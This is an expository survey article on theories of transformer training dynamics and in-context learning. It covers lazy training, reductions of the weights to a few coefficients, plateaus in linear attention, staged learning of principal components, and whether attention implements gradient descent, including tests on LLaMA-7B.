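# Why theories of transformer training track a few learned patterns, and what they explain about in-context learning

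## In-context learning and the difficulty of analysing how it is trained

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to take a task or an association from its prompt and apply it at once, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described this ability in GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 developed the ability even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. A network this large has far too many weights to follow one by one, so most researchers who want to explain how the ability develops look for a few patterns in the weights and track how strongly each one is present during training.

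The best-known form of in-context learning is the few-shot prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a capable model completes with "dog". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, so the model has to infer the task from the two completed pairs.

Continuing a prompt that repeats itself is simpler. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can continue with "sat on the mat" by copying what followed the same words earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], which works for any A and B, including random ones that never appeared together in training. They measure in-context learning by comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. A model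 that uses its context well should do better late in the text. Brown and colleagues instead score particular tasks, so the two measures may reflect different mechanisms.

In-weights learning, by contrast, stores information in the model's weights during training. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" uses an association stored this way, which is available whatever else the prompt contains. The difference also affects how models generalize. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), small transformers trained on artificial stimuli tended to apply general rules to information in their weights, but handled new material in the context by comparing it with individual examples. Models pretrained on natural language applied rules to the context too, and larger ones did so more.

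### A synthetic version of the task

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given a few-shot prompt learns something new or recognizes a task from its training. This is hard to settle for models trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly which tasks the text contains. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch on prompts made of numbers.

Each prompt used a new random vector $w$ of 20 numbers and random input vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$. Each input had a label $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The model received the pairs $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k$ and a new input $x_{\text{query}}$, and had to predict $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Because $w$ changed with every prompt, storing one $w$ in the weights would not help, and the model had to infer the labelling rule from the examples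 in the prompt.

Their network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it trained for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, it reached an error of 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches exactly zero at 20. Garg and colleagues calculated that if the network had memorized the 32 million vectors it saw in training and picked the closest, its error would still be about 0.2. When they trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the closest match would leave an error of about 0.5, but the network did about as well as before. This is good evidence that it had learned a procedure, though only for linear functions, which were all it saw in that experiment.

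The format has since become standard in theoretical work because researchers choose the data distribution and can therefore compute averages over it exactly.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From then on, each position has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to.

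Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, an attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ by multiplying with three trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The score of position $i$ as seen from position $j$ is $k_i \cdot q_j$. A function called the softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one:

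$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{k_m \cdot q_j}}.$$

The head then adds the weighted average of the values, $\sum_i a_{ij} v_i$, to position $j$. In a language model, this average includes only position $j$ and earlier positions.

In a small example, the input is the three tokens A B B, with embeddings (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and positions are ignored. The keys and values equal the embeddings, and the query matrix swaps the two entries of an embedding and doubles them, so the last B has the query (2, 0). Its dot products with the three keys are 2, 0 and 0, and their exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.389. The last position therefore puts 0.787 of its attention on A and about 0.107 on each B. The weighted average of the values is (0.787, 0.213), and adding it to the existing (0, 1) gives (0.787, 1.213), so the last position now carries information about A.

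Real transformers run many heads side by side and place feed-forward layers between the attention layers, but theorists usually simplify them. The attention scores depend on the keys and queries only through the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, so many analyses train that product as a single key-query matrix. In the example, this matrix is $2M$, where $M$ is the matrix that swaps two entries. Another common simplification is to drop the softmax and use the raw scores, as *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does. The result, called linear attention, is still not a linear function of the prompt, because it multiplies the prompt's entries together.

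### Why the training problem is hard

Training reduces a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights $W$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, using the update $W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \partial L/\partial W$ with a small step size $\eta$. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the weights follow a smooth path that obeys $dW/dt = -\partial L/\partial W$. This idealization, called gradient flow, lets theorists study training with differential equations.

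Theorists usually make some further simplifications:

- *Population loss* averages over the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample, which removes the randomness of the batches.
- *Small initialization* starts the weights near zero, so that whatever structure appears later comes from training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, go all the way and start every weight at exactly zero.
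- *Orthogonal* data vectors have a dot product of zero with one another. A weight update that makes a layer respond to one such vector leaves its response to the others alone.
- *Isotropic* data have no preferred direction. If one rotates all the vectors, the distribution stays the same, as with independent standard Gaussian entries.

Even so, the equations are rarely easy, as a network with just two weights shows. Let its output be the product $ab$, the correct output be 1, and the loss be $L = \tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ both give zero loss, but halfway between them, at $a=b=0$, the loss is ½. A convex (bowl-shaped) loss cannot be higher between two minima than it is at them, so this loss is non-convex, and the general guarantees for convex problems do not apply.

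The two weights also depend on each other. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

Each moves at a speed set by the other. If both start at 0.01, the loss hardly changes for a while and then drops quickly once they have grown. If both start at exactly zero, nothing ever happens. (The model of Muşat and colleagues escapes this trap because softmax attention with zero scores still averages over the tokens, and the output layer can begin to learn from that average.)

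The same dependence appears between the layers of a transformer. An induction head is a two-layer attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The later layer has little to match against until the earlier one has fetched the right information. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz, Hill and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout the training of transformers on synthetic data, and found three subcircuits whose interaction drives the formation of induction heads. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that much of the earlier theoretical work avoided this difficulty by training one component at a time and freezing the rest. That makes the mathematics easier but removes the interaction to be explained.

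Model size is another difficulty. Even the smallest GPT-3 model that Brown and colleagues trained has 125 million weights. In their 2026 survey of language-model theory, *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues put the largest current models in the trillions of weights and name scale as one of the two main obstacles to analysing how such models learn.

### The lazy approximation

One well-developed way to make the problem tractable is to study training in which the weights hardly move. The two-weight network trains this way if it starts at $a = 100$ and $b = 0$. Training only has to raise $b$ to about 0.01 for the network to output 1, and $a$ stays at 100 to six decimal places. The output is therefore practically $100b$ throughout training, which is linear in $b$, and this removes the non-convexity. When both weights start at 0.01, by contrast, both must grow a hundredfold.

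Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training and define it for nearly any model. Write $h(w)$ for the model's output with weights $w$, and $w_0$ for the initial weights. Training is lazy if the model behaves all along like its straight-line approximation

$$\bar h(w) = h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)(w - w_0),$$

where the derivative $Dh(w_0)$ records how the output responds to each weight at the start. They proved that if the initial output is zero and one multiplies the output by a large factor $\alpha$, then over any fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$. The true path and the straight-line path differ by only $1/\alpha^2$.

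Very wide networks can become lazy as well. In that limit, training is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), whether a very wide network becomes lazy depends on its width, learning rate and the scale of its initial weights. The opposite regime, in which the internal representations adapt, is called "rich" or "feature learning".

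The approximation is appealing because linear models are well understood. But its features, given by $Dh(w_0)$, are fixed before training begins, and lazy training changes only how much each feature contributes. An approximation that freezes an attention head's features at initialization therefore cannot describe how the head goes from spreading its attention evenly to concentrating on the previous token. In experiments, Chizat and colleagues generated data from a network with three neurons and trained a larger network on it. With small initial weights, the trained neurons lined up with the original three. In the lazy case, the network fitted the training data without recovering those neurons, and it predicted new data less accurately. Standard image networks also lost accuracy as they became lazy.

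Researchers still use the approximation for transformers. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds on training that are tight when the weights stay close to their starting point.

Lazy models can do some in-context learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed that kernel regression solves the linear task of Garg and colleagues for vectors $w$ absent from training. This works because a good approximate answer is proportional to $\sum_i y_i\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, which is a fixed cubic polynomial in the numbers of the prompt. A method whose features include cubic polynomials only has to find the right one and weight it. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with frozen random features on just four vectors $w$, chosen to spread evenly over three dimensions,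 and it solved the task almost perfectly for new ones. It needed about a million training prompts before it began to learn the task. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes the process more efficient, and their analysis covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

The gap in efficiency can be very large for nonlinear tasks. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) used labels that were a nonlinear function of $w \cdot x$ to compare two models. One applies a fixed nonlinear map before its trained attention, and the other applies attention to the raw inputs and learns the nonlinearity afterwards. With ample training data, the fixed-map model needs on the order of $d^k$ examples in its prompt to recover the degree-$k$ part of the function, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The other model needs on the order of $d$ examples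 to recover all parts at once. For $d = 20$ and $k = 3$, that is 8,000 examples against 20, ignoring constant factors.

The objection to the lazy approximation is narrower than people sometimes suggest. The approximation can account for in-context learning when a suitable feature is present from the start, but it cannot explain how a network builds a mechanism it did not have.

### One coefficient in place of a matrix

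The alternative sets no limit on how far the weights move and looks for a restriction on the *form* they take. In the A B B example the merged key-query matrix was $2M$. Suppose that throughout training it equals $cM$, where $M$ is fixed and only the number $c$ changes. Then $c$ alone describes how the head's behaviour changes, even though the change is large. At $c = 0$ the last B attends equally to all three tokens. At $c = 2$ it puts 0.787 of its attention on A, and at $c = 4$ it puts 0.965 there.

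The saving grows with the matrix. GPT-3 Medium, with 350 million weights, uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a merged matrix for one head has 1,048,576 entries. If it kept the form $cM$, an equation for $c$ would replace a million equations. (This is an idealization. The separate key and query matrices in that model pass through only 64 dimensions per head, and their product cannot equal every matrix of that size.)

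A matrix of the form $cM$, where $M$ is fixed, keeps that form during training if its gradient is a multiple of $M$ for every value of $c$, because each training step then changes only $c$. When several matrices behave this way together, the parameter settings described by their few coefficients form an invariant subspace, so gradient descent that starts inside it never leaves. Some analyses prove this from the symmetry of the data, while others assume it or reach a similar reduction in another way.

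Muşat and colleagues study a two-layer attention model that learns to recall item-label pairs from its prompt. The model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item vector, so $D = 100$ gives 280,000 weights. They prove that with zero initialization, population loss and isotropic data, 19 coefficients describe all the weights throughout training, whatever the value of $D$. In their experiments, only three of these coefficients mattered, and together those three form an induction head. Zhang and colleagues reduce one version of linear attention further, to a single coefficient that rises along an S-shaped curve and determines the model's output throughout training.

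Musat and colleagues extend the approach to a broad class of tasks and describe the outcome as "a handful of interpretable coordinates rather than millions of parameters". They prove that training that begins in the subspace stays there. In their experiments, training that began elsewhere moved towards the subspace, but they do not prove that this happens in general. The missing proof matters in practice because real networks start from random weights, which almost never lie exactly in the subspace.

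### What is possible, what training finds, and what large models do

Claims about in-context learning often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Constructing weights that implement an algorithm is enough to show that a transformer can represent it. Several researchers have written down weights by hand with which a transformer carries out gradient descent or a similar method on the examples in its prompt, and Gan and colleagues survey a number of these constructions. They do not show whether training would find such weights. The two-weight network, for example, can represent the correct answer, but gradient descent starting from $a=b=0$ never reaches it. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) goes further than most such work by also looking for the constructed mechanisms inside trained transformers.

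Determining what training finds requires analysing the path from initialization. Analyses that reduce this path to a few coefficients can establish which mechanism appears, in what order its parts form and how long that takes, but only for the architecture and data in the theorem. The experiment of Garg and colleagues also bears on this question. It established what a trained network could do without identifying the computation inside it.

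Only experiments on large language models can show what they do, and the evidence gets weaker as the models grow. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much a model's error falls along the text. They report strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of this learning in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for large models.

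## Linear regression from examples in the prompt

The regression task of Garg and colleagues becomes simple enough to solve on paper if a single layer of linear attention replaces the transformer. Zhang and colleagues used this to follow the layer's predictions from the start of training to the end. Each of their prompts has $N$ example pairs and a query. The inputs are vectors of $D$ numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records how strongly the entries vary and how they vary together. The labels are again $y_n = w \cdot x_n$, with a new standard Gaussian task vector $w$ in every prompt. The layer receives the prompt as a matrix $X$ with one column per example, made up of the $D$ numbers of the input and, below them, its label. The last column contains the query, with a 0 in place of the missing label. The number that the layer puts in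 that position is its prediction. Training lowers the population loss, which here is the average squared error of that one number.

### Reducing the prompt to one vector

With merged key-query matrices, a linear attention layer with $H$ heads outputs

$$X + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{H} W^V_i\, XX^\top\, W^{KQ}_i X .$$

The prediction depends on the prompt only through the query and $XX^\top$. This matrix contains the sums of inputs times labels that regression needs, and others that it doesn't, such as the sum of the squared labels. Zhang and colleagues start the weights that would bring in the unneeded sums at zero and prove that they stay at zero during training. The gradients of those weights contain averages of $w$, or of products of three of its entries, which are zero because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely.

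What remains is

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, \beta^\top U_i\, x_{\text{query}}, \qquad \beta = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n ,$$

where each head has one value weight $v_i$ and one $D \times D$ block $U_i$ of its merged key-query matrix. The vector $\beta$ is the correlation between inputs and labels within the prompt, and it carries everything the layer uses from the examples.

A small example shows why $\beta$ is useful. Let the task vector be $w = (3, 1)$ and the four inputs be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The labels are then 4, 2, −2 and −4, and averaging each input times its label gives $\beta = (3, 1) = w$. The match is exact because, across these four inputs, the square of each entry averages 1 and the product of the two entries averages 0. For random inputs whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, $\beta$ equals $w$ only on average, and the error shrinks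 as the prompt gets longer.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the $D^2$ products of an entry of $\beta$ with an entry of the query. Each product is cubic in the numbers of the prompt, like the features that Turnbull and Simon's frozen network needed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the layer is therefore equivalent to a two-layer linear network that takes these products as input. The equivalence holds throughout training, for any starting weights and any optimizer. Theorists had already solved the training of such linear networks in some cases, and those solutions apply here too.

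### The plateau and the sudden drop

The cleanest case is isotropic data, here with variance 1 for every entry. If the weights also start very small, the matrices $U_i$ of all heads become multiples of the identity matrix, and the layer's prediction at time $t$ is

$$\hat y = \sigma(t)\, \beta \cdot x_{\text{query}} .$$

One coefficient, $\sigma$, now describes all the weights. It obeys the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit:

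$$\tau \frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sqrt{D}\,\sigma\left(1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\infty}\right), \qquad \sigma_\infty = \frac{N}{N + D + 1}.$$

The time constant $\tau$ sets the unit of training time. The solution is

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}-1\right) + \sqrt{D}/w_{\text{init}}^2},$$

where $w_{\text{init}}$ is the overall size of the value weights at the start.

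As in the two-weight network $ab$, the growth rate is proportional to $\sigma$ itself, because the gradient of the value weights is proportional to the key-query weights and vice versa. So $\sigma$ grows exponentially, but it starts so small that the loss barely moves for a while, even though the weights are changing steadily in relative terms.

With $D = 4$ and $N = 31$, the sizes in the main simulations, the coefficient ends at 31/36, or about 0.86. If $w_{\text{init}}$ is 0.01, $\sigma$ starts at 0.00005. After 1.3 time constants, $\sigma$ has grown about 180-fold but the loss has fallen by less than 2%, so a sudden drop in the loss is not evidence of a sudden change in the weights. The coefficient reaches half its final value at 2.4 time constants and 99% of it at 3.6. Starting weights ten times smaller make the term $\sqrt{D}/w_{\text{init}}^2$ a hundred times larger, which delays the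 rise by $\ln(100)/4$, or about 1.15 time constants, without changing its shape.

The coefficient ends below 1 because $\beta$ is a noisy estimate of $w$, and shrinking a noisy estimate reduces its average squared error. The loss follows from the coefficient as

$$L = D\left(1 - 2\sigma + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_\infty}\right),$$

so in the example it falls from 4 to 0.56, which is 14% of where it began. Least squares would make no error at all here, since 31 noiseless examples are more than enough to determine four numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe the trained layer as approximately performing least squares, and for long prompts it does. With short prompts the approximation is fairly rough. Least squares corrects for the particular inputs in each prompt, whereas this layer has one fixed correction for all of them.

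Prompt length affects the formula only through the average of $1/N$. If the model trains on every prefix of a 31-example prompt, as language models do with text, the formula gives a final coefficient of about 0.61, because many of the prefixes are short.

For inputs that are not isotropic, nobody has a full formula for the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues can still estimate the length of the plateau, as $\tau \ln(1/w_{\text{init}})$ divided by the norm of $\Lambda^2$, and they know the end point:

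$$\hat y = \beta^\top\left(\Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda) I}{N}\right)^{-1} x_{\text{query}},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of an input. In between, the key-query matrices first line up with one pattern and then rotate towards another while the loss is dropping. A single coefficient on a fixed pattern can't describe that, so the full reduction depends on the isotropic data.

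The plateau also depends on small starting weights. In simulations, larger starting weights shortened it, and with the largest, the loss decayed exponentially from the first step, as in lazy training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that practical networks often fall between these two cases.

### Separate key and query matrices

Merging the key and query matrices looks like a harmless convenience, since the scores depend only on their product. It turns out to change the course of training a good deal. Zhang and colleagues also analysed the layer with separate matrices, mostly in the simplest version, where each head has a single key vector $k_i$ and a single query vector $q_i$:

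$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}).$$

With at least $D$ heads, this layer can represent every function the merged version can. But three small factors have to grow together instead of two, and each head handles only one direction.

The relevant directions are the principal components of the inputs, which are the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. The inputs vary independently along these directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that every subset of the components corresponds to a fixed point, a function at which the gradient is zero and training could stall. There are $2^D$ subsets in $D$ dimensions, so four dimensions give 16 fixed points and 20 dimensions give over a million. The merged layer has two fixed points, the zero function and the optimum.

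Training from small weights passes near only $D + 1$ of these fixed points. It starts with no component learned, then picks up the one with the largest variance, then the second largest, and so on. While a head's weights are small, its key and query vectors grow fastest along the largest component that no other head has taken, because the growth rate is proportional to $\lambda^2$. If the head lines up with that component exactly, and its three factors have equal size, its value weight obeys

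$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1 + \frac{1 + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5 .$$

Zhang and colleagues assume the exact alignment. They motivate this assumption with a calculation for the early phase and check it by showing that numerical solutions of this equation closely match the value weights in their simulations. The evidence for the order of learning is good, but it is a weaker kind of result than the formula for the merged layer.

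The equation also implies that $v$ initially grows at a rate proportional to $v^2$, so the first plateau lasts about $\tau/(\lambda^2 v(0))$. Making $v(0)$ ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer, whereas in the merged layer it only adds a fixed delay.

In one simulation the four components had variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, again with 31 examples per prompt. The formula predicts a loss of 1 before anything is learned, then 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 on the later plateaus, and 0.14 when training ends. The simulated loss curves settled at these values. Later plateaus lasted longer, and their timing varied more between runs.

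On the plateau after the layer has learned $m$ components, it approximately performs principal component regression, a standard statistical method that fits a linear model using only the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most. For instance, with two of the four components learned, it correctly predicts how the label depends on those two directions, given a long enough prompt, and ignores the rest. Both this layer and the merged layer end at the same function, but this one improves in steps while the merged layer gains the ability all at once.

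Each head in a real transformer has many key and query directions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of directions per head in a model with eight-dimensional inputs. The loss showed eight plateaus with one direction per head, four clear plateaus with two, and two plateaus with four. All the directions in a head share one value weight, and once this weight has grown for the first component, the head learns its other components quickly. Counting the drops in a loss curve can therefore underestimate how many components a model has learned.

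Zhang and colleagues repeated the four-dimensional simulations with softmax attention and changed nothing else. The merged version again had one abrupt drop in loss. The separate version had several, with phases of much slower training between them. These results are encouraging, but they come only from simulations on the same small regression task, and the equations above do not cover softmax attention.

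### A version with one logistic curve per direction

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved a closely related model and got staged learning with a *merged* key-query matrix. In their task the labels are vectors, $y = Wx$, with a different matrix $W$ for each task. The inputs have variance $s_\alpha$ along direction $\alpha$, and a coefficient $a_\alpha$ measures how far the model has learned that direction. Each coefficient follows its own logistic equation,

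$$\tau_\alpha \frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = 2a_\alpha\left(1 - \frac{a_\alpha}{a_\alpha^\infty}\right), \qquad a_\alpha^\infty = \frac{N}{(N+1)s_\alpha + \sum_\gamma s_\gamma},$$

where the time constant $\tau_\alpha$ is proportional to $1/s_\alpha^2$. A direction with half the variance takes roughly four times as long.

The difference from the merged layer of Zhang and colleagues probably comes from the labels. When a label is a single number, each head has one value weight, which all directions share. When a label is a vector, the value weights form a matrix and each direction has its own pair of factors. Staged learning depends on whether the directions can grow independently, so with vector labels it doesn't need separate keys and queries.

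The exact solution relies on the strong assumption that the task matrices $W$ and the starting weights all have the same principal directions as the inputs. Real data is unlikely to satisfy this.

Mainali and Teixeira also looked for signs of staged learning in small attention-only language models with one to four layers. They tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, which measures how many directions carry most of a matrix's strength. If a network learns its strongest directions first, the effective rank should dip and then recover. In the models with two or more layers, it dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, especially in the key-query matrices. It did not dip in the one-layer model, which does not learn in context. This fits the theory, but a dip in rank could have other causes, and the measurement does not show that the directions correspond to principal components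 of the text.

### When the examples in a prompt resemble one another

In all these models, the examples in a prompt are drawn independently, but neighbouring passages of real text are usually closely related. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds correlations between examples to the regression task. The entries within one input stay uncorrelated, but the inputs at positions $a$ and $b$ of the prompt have correlation $K_{ab}$. In the experiments, this correlation decays exponentially with the distance between the two positions.

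If the query is independent of the examples, a correlated prompt is worth the same as a shorter independent one. Its effective length is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,N, \qquad k_2 = \frac1N\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. For independent examples $k_2 = 1$ and nothing changes. The experiments used 128 examples and $\rho = 0.01$. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.61 and those two apart 0.37, $k_2$ comes to about 2.15 and the 128 examples are worth about 60.

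Letey and colleagues calculate the error after training but not how training reaches it. Putting the same correlations into the equations of Zhang and colleagues replaces $N$ with $N/k_2$. The early growth rate does not depend on $N$, so the plateau lasts about as long as before and only the end point changes. In the 31-example case, with the same correlation between neighbours, the coefficient would end at about 0.75 instead of 0.86.

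The error goes down, however, when the query is also correlated with the examples, as the next sentence of a text is with the last few, because the examples most like the query are the most informative about its label. Linear attention gained modestly from this. Softmax attention gained much more, which Letey and colleagues attribute to its ability to put more weight on examples that resemble the query. Linear attention can use only sums over the whole prompt. This is the clearest sign so far that linear attention leaves out something that matters on realistic data, and experiments with independent examples would not have shown it. The formula holds only for weak correlations, and the method behind it can fail when they extend over a distance comparable to the whole prompt.

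### Attention as gradient descent on the prompt

The function $\sigma\,\beta\cdot x_{\text{query}}$ can also be read as the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. For a few years, this reading attracted more attention than the training dynamics. Suppose the linear model is $\hat y = u\cdot x$, starting from $u = 0$. The loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_n (u\cdot x_n - y_n)^2$ has gradient $-\beta$ at zero, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $u = \eta\beta$, and the model predicts $\eta\,\beta\cdot x_{\text{query}}$. The attention layer computes the same thing with $\sigma$ in place of $\eta$. The coefficient that rises along the S-shaped curve is therefore the step size, and 31/36 is the best step size for 31 examples in four dimensions.

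von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built this equivalence into an explicit set of weights. One linear attention head can change every label $y_n$ in the prompt by the amount that a gradient step would change the model's prediction for $x_n$, and can do the same for the query. Further layers can repeat the step on the changed labels. They then proposed the hypothesis in their title for transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, while expecting results from linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

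Their first experiment compared a trained layer with their construction, using ten-dimensional inputs and ten examples per prompt. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size, and its predictions matched that step's almost perfectly. Weights halfway between the trained and the constructed ones worked equally well, which suggests that the two are the same solution.

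This is strong evidence about the layer, but calling the result "gradient descent" adds less than it seems to. Once the unneeded weights are zero, a single linear layer can only compute $\beta^\top U x_{\text{query}}$ for some matrix $U$. Every function of this form is a gradient step with some preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the step by different amounts in different directions, so training could hardly have found anything else. The experiment does show that the unneeded weights play no role and that the trained $U$ is the identity times a good step size.

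Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that this is the best such a layer can do. For Gaussian inputs, the lowest possible loss belongs to one gradient step with a particular preconditioner. Along a principal component with variance $\lambda_i$, it multiplies the step by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac1N\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

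Zhang and colleagues reached this same end point from the training dynamics. With the earlier variances of 0.4 to 0.1, the step is 3.3 times larger along the weakest component than along the strongest. Dividing by the variance alone would make it four times larger, but the second term in the denominator shrinks the step more along the weak directions, which 31 examples measure less reliably. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) characterizes the optimum for a different data distribution. Neither result shows that training reaches the optimum, but Ahn and colleagues note that Ruiqi Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that it does for a single layer.

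Less has been proved about deeper models. Ahn and colleagues prove that at certain points where the gradient of the training loss is zero, a model with several layers carries out several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They do not prove that these points are optimal, but a trained three-layer model matched the predicted structure and had a loss close to zero. Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper linear models outperform plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs between steps, which corrects for the loss curving more in some directions than others.

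In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied the question in full transformers, including softmax and feed-forward layers. They also constructed weights, both for gradient descent and for a method that updates an exact regression solution one example at a time. They compared trained models with textbook methods on eight-dimensional problems. The predictions of their main model, which had 16 layers, agreed closely with ordinary least squares. They agreed much less well with a single gradient step, or with one pass through the examples that took a gradient step on each. Which method matched best depended on the model's depth and the noise in the data.

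Many gradient steps would approach the least-squares answer, and so would faster methods, so we can't tell which method the model uses just because its predictions agree with least squares. Mainali and Teixeira cite evidence from Fu and colleagues that transformers may learn something closer to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Akyürek and colleagues recovered $w$ from the activations of the late layers, which supports the idea that the model estimates a task vector internally, but they call this evidence preliminary.

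### The test on LLaMA-7B

All these models were trained only on regression prompts. Some researchers thought the equivalence also held for language models, which are trained on text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, cite a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues that described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of the model's weights. Shen and colleagues tested this mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights.

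Using four text-classification datasets, Shen and colleagues put one, two, four or eight labelled examples in the model's prompt and recorded its output on new inputs. Separately, they fine-tuned the model by gradient descent on the same examples and tested it with no examples in the prompt. If in-context learning and gradient descent were the same algorithm, the outputs should agree. In some runs they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, because von Oswald and colleagues' construction places the implicit linear model there.

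Accuracy alone can hide differences, so Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. The overlap between in-context learning and any kind of fine-tuning was clearly smaller than the overlap between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also learned much less from a few examples than in-context learning did. On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, an accuracy Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to what in-context learning achieved with far fewer.

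A second argument came from the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order cannot matter. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed. They changed more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two methods for which order can matter.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning in a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning that model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis that the gradient steps act on a small implicit model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues could not search every place where such a model might be, and one value matrix is only a guess at its location. They acknowledge this and conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Order sensitivity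 doesn't settle the question either, because tokens in a language model attend only to earlier ones, so even a model that ran gradient steps internally would probably weight the examples unequally.

Their objection about sparsity is weaker. The constructed key and query matrices are almost entirely zeros (over 99.99% at LLaMA's size), unlike the real matrices. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction. Rotating the key and query matrices together fills them with nonzero numbers without changing any attention score. The objection about training data is harder to answer, because training on text doesn't favor learning a regression algorithm as strongly as training only on regression problems does.

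Even after this test, *Learning without training* (2025) still lists implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis. It also notes that work on the link between in-context learning and gradient descent in standard transformers has mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs. Such pairs are only a small part of what people put in prompts. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that softmax transformers may classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product in the plain gradient step with a measure of similarity between inputs.

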